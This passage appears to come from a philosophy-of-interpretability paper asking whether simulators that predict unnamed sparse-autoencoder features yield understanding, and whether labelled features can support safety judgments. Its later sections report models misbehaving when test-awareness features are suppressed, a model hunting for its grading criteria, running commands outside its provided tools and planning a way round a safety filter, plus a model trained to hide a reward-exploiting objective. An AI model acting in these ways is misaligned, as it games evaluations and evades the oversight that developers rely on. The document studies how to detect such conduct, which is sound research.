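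Mistakes could again help to distinguish a simulator that copies its own feature from one that follows a rule. If the simulator's own feature also fires on years and the unnamed feature doesn't, a simulator that copies would wrongly predict firing on years. One that follows a rule could learn the exception from passages in which years are unmarked. Switching off the simulator's own feature would be a weaker test, because a simulator that follows the rule "fires on sarcasm" also has to recognise sarcasm, and its predictions would fail too.

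If the simulator predicts by copying, it has a slightly different version of the feature. The researcher can already run the original, which gives her exact activations but no understanding, so it is hard to see why a less exact copy would give the simulator any. People do sometimes count this kind of imitation as understanding one another. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, recalls that the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted causal explanation with an understanding that comes from re-experiencing what someone else has lived through. But Dilthey was writing about texts, artworks and actions that express a person's life, which a feature's activation doesn't obviously do.

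### Understanding as sound circuitry

A recent definition of AI understanding is based on the mechanism behind the simulator's predictions, regardless of whether the simulator has a theory. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Every morning, new jurors read the notes on the table, add their own and leave. Some are experts and some are guessing, and none of them sees the whole case, but the jury still has to return one verdict. Similarly, a model's layers add their results to a shared record, and many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, an arrangement Queloz and Beckmann call polyphony.

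Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Roughly, a mechanism is sound if its internal states correspond to the things that matter in the subject and to how those things depend on one another, and if the model gets its answers right by using that correspondence. The model must have the mechanism, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the mechanism must control the output. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general the mechanism is) from its hold (how reliably the mechanism determines what the model does).

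By this definition, a good score is not enough for understanding. In one experiment they describe, GPT-2 learned to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it relied partly on actors' names. Swapping in an actor whose films usually got the opposite verdict often reversed its answer. A network can also have some understanding despite a bad score. Another network learned to predict the next turn of Manhattan taxis, then did badly when researchers forced the taxi into detours. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate street map from its activations. The network had done badly because it lost track of where it was on the map.

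Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a language model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, because separate mechanisms may support them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway produces an estimate near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. Asked how it did this, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and afterward correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

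So the simulator may have a sound mechanism for predicting the feature even though it fails to name the pattern. Any explanation it gave of how it predicts might be false. On this definition, we could claim at most that it understands the feature with respect to prediction. Because it was given only text and activations, it would still have no information about how the other network computes the feature or what later layers do with it.

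Researchers would have to look inside the simulator to support even that claim, and they might face the original problem again. The definition requires an independent reason for interpreting the simulator's states in a particular way. If people have no word for what activates the unnamed feature, they may have none for the matching states in the simulator. They could still edit passages and check whether both networks respond to the same edits. They could also switch off the matching states and see whether the predictions fail. Good results would be evidence that the simulator has a sound mechanism, but researchers still wouldn't know what it had understood.

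The definition may also be too broad. A pocket calculator has internal states that correspond to numbers and uses that correspondence to get sums right, yet few people think it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann defend their use of "understand" with the example of a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. She can't learn from a benchmark score of 95% whether the model has followed the causes of this disease or only the usual wording of case reports. They argue that when she asks which it has done, she is asking whether it understands, even if she doesn't use that word. But people can also ask whether a thermometer is responding to heat or to sunlight on its casing without thinking that a good thermometer understands heat.

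Razeghi reserves understanding for people, who interpret from within a history and have to answer for their interpretations. Someone who accepts that restriction will deny that the simulator understands, whatever researchers find inside it. People who accept the restriction and people who reject it can still agree on whether the simulator's mechanism follows what the feature depends on, though a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary text does not settle that question.

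### Can the researcher borrow the simulator's understanding?

People rely all the time on experts whose reasons they couldn't follow. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives a long list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. (He had asked a mechanic about only one of them, presumably.) He argues that such beliefs can be rational when they fit the pattern

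$$B \text{ has good reasons to believe that } A \text{ has good reasons to believe that } p$$

even if $B$ could never assess $A$'s reasons. In his view, trying to check everything oneself would leave a person with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Hardwig makes the same case for knowledge, using a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If people can't know things through others, hardly anyone in modern physics knows the results of their own field. So he suggests that someone can know a thing "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it.

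The researcher with the simulator seems to be in a similar position when she believes that the unnamed feature will fire on a certain token, but there are two differences. First, Hardwig thinks of experts as people who have carried out a long inquiry, and he requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. The language model may not have reasons in that sense. Second, his layperson can check a doctor only by asking other doctors, whereas the researcher can run the network and compare the predictions with the true activations. Those comparisons let her trust the simulator as people trust a thermometer, and so know where the feature will probably fire.

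That still isn't understanding. Hardwig himself imagines hearing from a leading physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle but having no idea what a quark is. Shevchenko's *On epistemic dependence* (2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the drawbacks of accepting such dependence uncritically.

Alison Hills explains why the gap exists. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who hears from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong and believes it without thinking further. Eleanor may know that it's wrong, but she doesn't understand why, because she can't give the reasons or apply them to a new case. In Hills's later account, a person who understands why $p$ is true because of $q$ can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer $p$ from $q$, work back from $p$ to $q$, and do both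 when the facts are slightly different. One person can give another knowledge in a single sentence, but these abilities usually take practice.

Testimony can still lead to understanding when the listener already has most of the abilities it requires. A researcher who hears that a feature fires on digits in brackets can immediately tell what should happen if someone removes the brackets, because she already knows how to recognise digits and brackets. The simulator's output for the unnamed feature is a row of numbers, which she can't connect with any ability she already has. On Hills's account, she therefore meets none of the requirements for understanding except believing that the feature will fire.

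She may well feel that she understands it anyway. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told people about invented natural phenomena, such as glowing rocks, and asked how well they understood them. People rated their understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they did not read the explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret, so it seems to depend on people feeling that they could look the explanation up. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found a similar effect with the internet. After people had searched online for explanations, they expected to be better at explaining unrelated matters without the internet. Neither experiment used simulators or features, but a simulator that answers within seconds is at least as accessible as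 a scientist's published work.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warn of the same danger in laboratories. Scientists who use AI tools may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those the tools can test. The second illusion is a particular risk for work on features, because researchers who study only the features a language model can describe may take these for a fair sample of what the network represents.

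### Can person and machine understand together?

Hardwig has a second proposal for readers who dislike the idea of knowing something without understanding it. Perhaps no single physicist is entitled to say "I know", and only the group can say "we know". Suppose one person knows $m$ and another knows $n$. A third learns $m$ from the first and knows that $m$ implies $o$. A fourth learns $n$ and $o$ from the others and concludes $p$. Together they have every step of the argument, though none of them has all of it. A group could understand a phenomenon in the same way if its members held all the parts of an explanation between them.

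Together, the researcher and the simulator understand the unnamed feature only if the simulator already understands it alone. The researcher knows how the network is built and how to run it, and the simulator can predict where the feature fires. But understanding the feature also requires knowing what the passages have in common that makes it fire. The researcher doesn't know this, and combining the two won't supply it if the simulator doesn't know it either.

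In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because he always has the notebook with him, consults it without effort and trusts it. A simulator that is always at hand might extend a researcher's knowledge of where the feature fires in the same way. But the notebook adds to the facts Otto knows, and he can use an address once he has read it.

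Someone who regards understanding as an ability could still argue that the researcher and simulator together understand the feature, because they can answer many what-if questions about it. But as with the oracle, a researcher can get all the answers by running the network and still not understand the feature, so she has to do more than ask for them. She might use the simulator to find promising edits, make them, and record which ones change the activation, though in doing this she would begin to understand the feature herself.

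Joint understanding seems best thought of as a stage on the way to a person's own understanding. It resembles the loop that Razeghi describes for law and education, where a person asks, the model produces a candidate reading, and the person tests it against the sources and asks again. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a 2026 argument by Boge and colleagues that even a scientist's private grasp of a phenomenon becomes scientific understanding only when it takes the form of an explanation that other scientists can follow. A researcher and a simulator that can only produce more predictions don't yet have such an explanation.

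### Is the feature beyond anyone's understanding?

In work on computer simulation from 2004 and 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person doesn't know everything about the process that bears on whether to accept its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person couldn't know all this, given their nature. A language model's prediction comes from billions of multiplications, and although anyone can look up any one of them, no one can survey them all. A pessimist could conclude that if only such a process can predict the feature, nobody understands the feature and perhaps nobody ever will.

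Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, a shortage of evidence connecting a model to what it represents, prevents understanding more than opacity does. She starts with a simple case, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The two kinds soon ended up in separate areas. People can learn from this that mild preferences could segregate a city, even if the model is run in a programming language they can't read. But the model couldn't explain why any real city was segregated until researchers had evidence that such preferences cause people to move.

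Here the simulator is the model, and the unnamed feature is what it models. Link uncertainty is high, because a score of 0.9 on ordinary text doesn't show that the simulator responds to what the feature depends on. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by editing passages and checking whether the simulator's predictions remain right. If they remained right under every edit, researchers would have strong evidence linking the simulator to the feature, but they still wouldn't know what activates either one. Sullivan seems right that opacity needn't block understanding, since everyone can state the rule in Schelling's model without seeing the details beneath it. But the simulator's opacity hides the rule itself, which people need in order to understand the feature.

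Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, makes a related point about AI systems in general. Even if people learned which properties of the world each part of a network tracks, the properties would probably be so complex that they looked arbitrary. He replies to the pessimist that one system can serve as an idealised model of another. This reply addresses what he calls the rationalization objection to methods that explain a complex network by building a simpler model of it. Critics say the simpler model works in a completely different way and sometimes gives different answers, so it can only rationalise what the network did. Fleisher answers that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects and still help people understand them.

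LIME, the method he uses as his example, approximates a network's behaviour near a single input. For a feature's activation on a short text, the approximation could be

$$\hat{a} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ stays in the text and 0 if someone deletes it. Suppose the unnamed feature has an activation of 8 at the end of "The train was late again", 2 without "again", 3 without "late", and 8 if any other single word goes. Weights of 6 for "again" and 5 for "late", with $w_0 = -3$, reproduce these values. If both words go, the formula gives −3, which is impossible if activations can't be negative. It is wrong about the network's workings and wrong in that case, but it tells a person which two words matter here.

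In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez agrees that approximate models are the best way to understand opaque systems, even though they aren't entirely faithful. He also holds that a merely functional understanding of a system gives people less than they want from an explanation.

This defence works better for the formula than for the simulator. An idealised model helps because it leaves things out, but the simulator is a language model with billions of parameters, often larger than the network it predicts. The researcher doesn't need the simulator to build the formula either, since she can get the true activations by running the network. Fleisher's argument therefore gives her a reason to look for small, rough models of the feature, and a reply to anyone who complains that they are rough.

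*Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the paper by Claus Beisbart, sorts out much of this disagreement by asking a narrower question. Someone learns from a network's output that $p$ is the case, as when a network trained on past weather forecasts tomorrow's temperature. Does she thereby understand why $p$? *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets five conditions for this, and the researcher with the simulator fares as follows:

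| Condition | The researcher and the unnamed feature |
|---|---|
| She has an explanation, for instance one that names a cause, with nothing irrelevant in it | She has only predictions |
| The explanation is correct, at least in its main points | She has none to check |
| She accepts it | She has none to accept |
| She can draw inferences from it | She has to run the simulator |
| She has good reason to accept it | The score supports the predictions, not an explanation |

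Beisbart mainly worries that a network might contain an explanation that nobody knows. Scientists then couldn't accept the explanation or reason with it, so most of the other conditions for understanding would fail too. He grants that people can meet weaker versions of the conditions, and that they can use networks in longer investigations to discover parts of an explanation. This is close to what Sullivan and other optimists have in mind, so he regards the two sides as largely compatible.

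His assessment fits the unnamed feature. When the task is prediction, the simulator may meet Queloz and Beckmann's definition, but no person understands why the feature fires. However, Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time, and nothing in the case shows that people couldn't learn why it fires.

### Testing whether the machine can teach

Mario Krenn and colleagues propose in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) that an AI system has gained scientific understanding if it can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, use them in a new context, and pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher counts as having understood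 the theory.

Questioning the teacher is important because people can also gain understanding from a good textbook, which has none. The test is better at confirming understanding than at ruling it out, because a simulator might have a sound mechanism for the unnamed feature but be unable to teach it. It might explain badly, or the pattern might be too complicated for people.

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) sets the same questions for people and machines and doesn't require anyone to teach. It tests how much someone knows about a phenomenon, whether they can explain it, and whether they can work out how it would differ in other circumstances. This would tell us more than a yes or no, because the simulator would do very well at predicting where the unnamed feature fires, possibly well at predicting what would happen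 if someone edited the passage, and badly at explaining why.

De Regt, who co-authored the benchmark, says in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), that he is "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding" when a machine does well. This is a little surprising, since he holds that understanding is a skill and requires no particular feeling. Either the benchmark doesn't test the whole skill, or he hesitates for a reason other than skill.

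The best evidence that machines can teach people something they have no name for comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They took positions where two versions of the program, the stronger by 75 rating points, preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction $v$ in one layer's activity that satisfied

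$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ at every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the layer's activations along the chosen and the rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, keeps most of them at zero. The result is a feature in the sense used here, and it comes without a name. For concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid, they reversed the inequality.

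The team tested whether each direction's concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, students learned much more from the concept's own positions than from random ones, and 50 rounds of training brought them to a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play.

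The team also wanted concepts that people didn't already have. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity that AlphaZero's positions produced than from the activity that the human positions produced. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both stages.

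Four leading grandmasters then took the place of the student network. They tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again on further positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most strong players would take a pawn on the side of the board where they are attacking, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to start regrouping on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood plans like this one and hadn't just memorised moves.

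Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice on difficult positions. Agreeing with AlphaZero's moves is also a form of prediction, so the players' comments matter as evidence that they had grasped the plans. Because the team had discarded every concept that a student network couldn't learn, the result shows that some unnamed concepts can be taught, but not that most can. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that people can't learn what a network represents until someone puts it into words.

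Researchers could run the same experiment on the unnamed feature. Volunteers would predict its activations in new passages, study several hundred passages marked with its activations, and then try again on passages they hadn't seen. A second group would study passages marked for a different feature, to show how much of any improvement came from practice alone. The answers would be easier to check than in chess, where nobody knows for certain which move is best, because running the network always gives the true activation. Volunteers who improved could also predict which edits would stop the feature from activating. If several of them agreed and were right, they would probably soon find a name for it.

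## Can a safety judgment rest on a predictive description?

Once a feature has a name, people can act on it. A developer who finds a feature labelled "deception" might set up an alarm that goes off when the feature fires, or might tell a regulator that the feature never fired in any test. The alarm is useful only if the feature seldom fires when the model is honest. The test result is reassuring only if the feature fires nearly every time the model deceives someone. Both uses also depend on the feature behaving the same way in situations unlike the tests.

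A simulation score doesn't directly test any of these assumptions. It measures how well the description predicts the feature's activations, not how those activations relate to what the model was doing.

### What the label would have to mean

Suppose a feature fires on stories about con artists, forged letters and unfaithful spouses. "Deception" describes it well, and a simulator could use that label to predict its activations accurately. But the feature might fire when the model is only writing a spy novel and stay inactive when the model deceives a user without mentioning deception.

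*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role-play and honest mistakes don't meet this definition. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, so researchers have to decide what counts as deception before they can check a label against examples.

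Even then, the label wouldn't show what to do about the feature. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms a model might use to withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware. Another withholds public figures' home addresses. A third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A developer should remove the first mechanism and keep the other two, but the same label could describe all three.

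### Two calculations

Imagine a feature that fires equally strongly on 10,010 of a million tokens. On 10,000 of them the text is about someone lying, and the description picks these out perfectly. On the other 10 the model itself is deceiving a user, and the description misses every one. The simulation score is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 989{,}990}{10{,}010 \times 990{,}000}} \approx 0.9995$$

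If the feature fired ten times as strongly on those 10 tokens, the score would still be 0.95. The more dangerous mistake is for the description to predict that the feature will also fire on the 10 deceptive tokens when it fires only on the 10,000. The score is again 0.9995. A test on a few short excerpts would probably miss both mistakes.

The other calculation leaves the description out and asks how well the feature itself detects deception. Suppose 1 response in 100,000 is deceptive, and the feature fires on 90% of the deceptive responses and 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million responses, we would expect:

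| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | 90 | 10 |
| Honest responses | 10,000 | 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the feature would have to fire on no more than 0.0009% of honest responses.

A response that the feature doesn't flag has about a one-in-a-million chance of being deceptive. That is only ten times lower than the overall rate of 1 in 100,000, so the chance is low mainly because deception is rare. The feature is useful for choosing what to read, since a flagged response is about 900 times more likely than average to be deceptive. Someone who read all 10,090 flagged responses would find 90 deceptive ones, while the same number of random responses would probably contain none.

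The 90% catch rate is also hard to measure. Collecting 100 natural examples of deception would mean judging about 10 million responses, so researchers make artificial examples instead. The feature may catch 90% of the artificial examples but a much smaller share of the natural ones.

### Labelled features in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the model, uses features to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. In tests that tempted the model to misbehave, the features that had grown most active included ones labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". A language model wrote most of the labels, but people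 labeled the features of special interest after reading passages that activated them and checking which tokens they promote.

None of these labels mentions a test. The researchers inferred the connection and had to pick these features out of lists that also included word fragments, C# code and colons in structured data. In a test about financial crimes, the feature that had grown most was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". A person had written that label, but the feature presumably responds to something broader, such as playing a role.

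The team therefore tested what the features do. On 100 invented scenarios, the normal model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed ten features and four other directions, one at a time. Each time, the model mentioned tests less often, and for some of the directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. When they steered along ten random features with the same strength, it never misbehaved. The effect was weaker in other scenarios, with misconduct rising to only a few percent on a test of research sabotage and staying at zero on the financial test.

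Anthropic's researchers also checked whether the four features predict behaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features separated good from bad behaviour better than chance, but weakly. The researchers concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The steering and its random controls support this conclusion much more than the labels do. Without the labels, though, the researchers would have known only that suppressing certain directions causes misconduct, not that recognising tests was involved. They acknowledged that a direction might mix awareness of tests with something about ethics, but thought this unlikely.

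By 2026, Anthropic was using features to search training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The team chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). A program flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of values from a comparison set. So each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong with them, and 50 features could flag up to half. The team therefore had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

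This search found real problems. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model looked through a computer's files for the criteria it would be graded on. In another transcript, a feature labelled "security bypass" fired while the model worked out how to run commands outside its provided tools.

In one case from a separate study of overly aggressive actions, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned a way around the filter, and features for secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote the plan down, although the text mentioned neither. The filter caught this attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script. Output from another tool, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model had regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features had responded to the evasion,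 not to a belief by the model that it was wrong. A "deception" feature could likewise fire without showing that the model intended to deceive.

The team also found that a good label can mislead someone who wants to change the model. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired while the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and access tokens. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse to continue, and suppressing it made the model finish the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct, but stronger amplification reduced it.

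Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results from a model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions indicated test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Training rewards descriptions from which another model can reconstruct the activations, but it doesn't directly reward faithfulness, and the descriptions sometimes include invented details. The difference between tests and real use is therefore better evidence of test awareness than the 26% alone.

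So far, features seem to be supporting evidence in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists feature monitoring as a follow-up to cases in which the model deceived by omission. In the card for its successor, Opus 4.6, Anthropic says only that it "experimented with" SAE features and other methods in its alignment assessment. In the card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". It cites its August 2026 Risk Report and attributes the rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence from models' behavior rather than their features.

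### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can check an audit much better when they know what the model is hiding. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. One invented error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

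An auditor with an SAE can start from an odd answer, see which features are active on it, and read the training documents that activate those features most. A wrong label wastes some time but doesn't determine the auditor's conclusion, because the auditor goes on to check the documents. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no SAE, had also done well on this task. The exercise shows that features can lead people to a hidden objective, but not that they are the only way to find it. It also gives little evidence about auditing a model without such an objective, where auditors would have to decide when to stop looking.

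### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a simpler task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, text that makes a model act against its safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as those asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

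The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can fit the weights to labelled examples without knowing what the resulting direction means. The team measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher value than a random harmless one. The probe reached 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features couldn't separate the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

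So the best detector had no description. It may have performed best because its training targeted what the team wanted to detect, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct activity in general. Smith and colleagues also considered that the network may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find.

Interpretable features did help the team correct the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference, which would otherwise have skewed the probe as well.

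Marks doubts that we can learn much about SAEs from the experiment. He argues that even a perfect SAE needn't give a detector that works better on new data, because relying on a few understandable concepts may not help with this task. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that his own pessimism came from several failures together, and that a method worth using should work on tasks people care about.

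Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of detectors didn't consistently improve its performance. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, replies that such comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they use cleaner data than real applications do.

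Even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a probe scores 0.1% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and the rest below. Its AUROC is then 0.999. But if 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompts also flags about 100 harmless ones for every harmful one. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary conversation. If 1 response in 100,000 were deceptive, about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered this performance promising but not sufficient for a robust defence.

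### Failures too rare to meet in tests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants explanations because some failures are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one response in a billion. A test of a million responses has a 0.1% chance of including such a failure. If the model gives a billion responses after deployment, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

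An explanation could reveal the risk without an example of the failure. Suppose the model fails only when two conditions hold together, and each holds on 1 input in 30,000. A million random inputs would include each condition about 33 times but probably never both. Someone who knew the mechanism could measure each condition separately and estimate

$$\frac{1}{30{,}000} \times \frac{1}{30{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{900{,}000{,}000}$$

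This estimate assumes that the conditions are independent, so it would be far too low if an attacker deliberately brought about both. ARC's "heuristic arguments" are meant for this kind of reasoning. Researchers using them treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and then revise the estimate.

Ordinary descriptions don't help here, because researchers write them from firings they have already seen. ARC's explanations would have to follow the network's structure, but people wouldn't necessarily be able to read them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar hope for jailbreaks. People can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

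The argument about sampling is sound, but nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a large language model. Compact proofs give guarantees for every input, but only for tiny networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion in transformers with up to four layers. Methods that extrapolate from the network's activations did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that selection, did better still. A targeted search can therefore sometimes find what random tests miss, but researchers first need some idea of which output to look for.

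### One safeguard among several

Nanda used to think interpretability was the most realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive model can control what it writes more easily than what happens inside it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that interpretability methods have flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. To prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, researchers would need to know that they hadn't missed one, and it isn't clear how much of the network they would have to understand to be sure.

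He therefore recommends combining imperfect methods. Internal evidence can be valuable if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. For example, if two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive responses and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those responses get past both. Adding the second detector doesn't help if it misses the same responses as the first.

This makes it important to find out how safeguards fail, as well as how often. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of a later Anthropic system card, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same could happen if one language model labels a feature and a closely related one sorts the transcripts flagged by that feature.

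In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team now tests its methods on measurable tasks connected to safety goals. He cites work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective.

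ARC and Nanda disagree less about the evidence than about which problem to work on. Nanda accepts that high reliability may be out of reach and wants to make deception harder and riskier for models that arrive before superintelligence. That is a good reason to use a validated detector, which in his view needn't come with an explanation. But it doesn't resolve ARC's concern about rare failures that would be unacceptable even once, because nobody can validate a detector on failures they can't produce.

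### The comparison with medicine

Doctors often trust treatments they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. He adds that theories about mechanisms have often misled medicine, so it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one.

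Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They argue that people can be justified in believing an opaque program's results if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. Such evidence includes the program's track record, expert judgment and checks of the software. They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a result still needs ethical reasons to act on it.

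Drug trials measure the outcome that matters, such as pain or death, so the comparison with them supports trusting a detector that researchers have tested on deception itself. It doesn't support trusting a description on the strength of its simulation score, which measures only how well the description predicts the feature's activations.

A medical treatment can improve a measurement that predicts an outcome and still make the outcome worse. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died or had a cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

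Predicted firing is even further from the outcome. Let $p$ be the activation that a description predicts, $f$ the actual activation, and $d$ whether the model is deceiving someone. From the correlations of $p$ with $f$ and with $d$, we can only conclude that

$$r_{fd} \ge r_{pf}\,r_{pd} - \sqrt{(1-r_{pf}^2)(1-r_{pd}^2)}$$

If the simulation score $r_{pf}$ is 0.9 and $r_{pd}$ is 0.4, the right-hand side is about −0.04, so the feature's firing could have no relation to deception.

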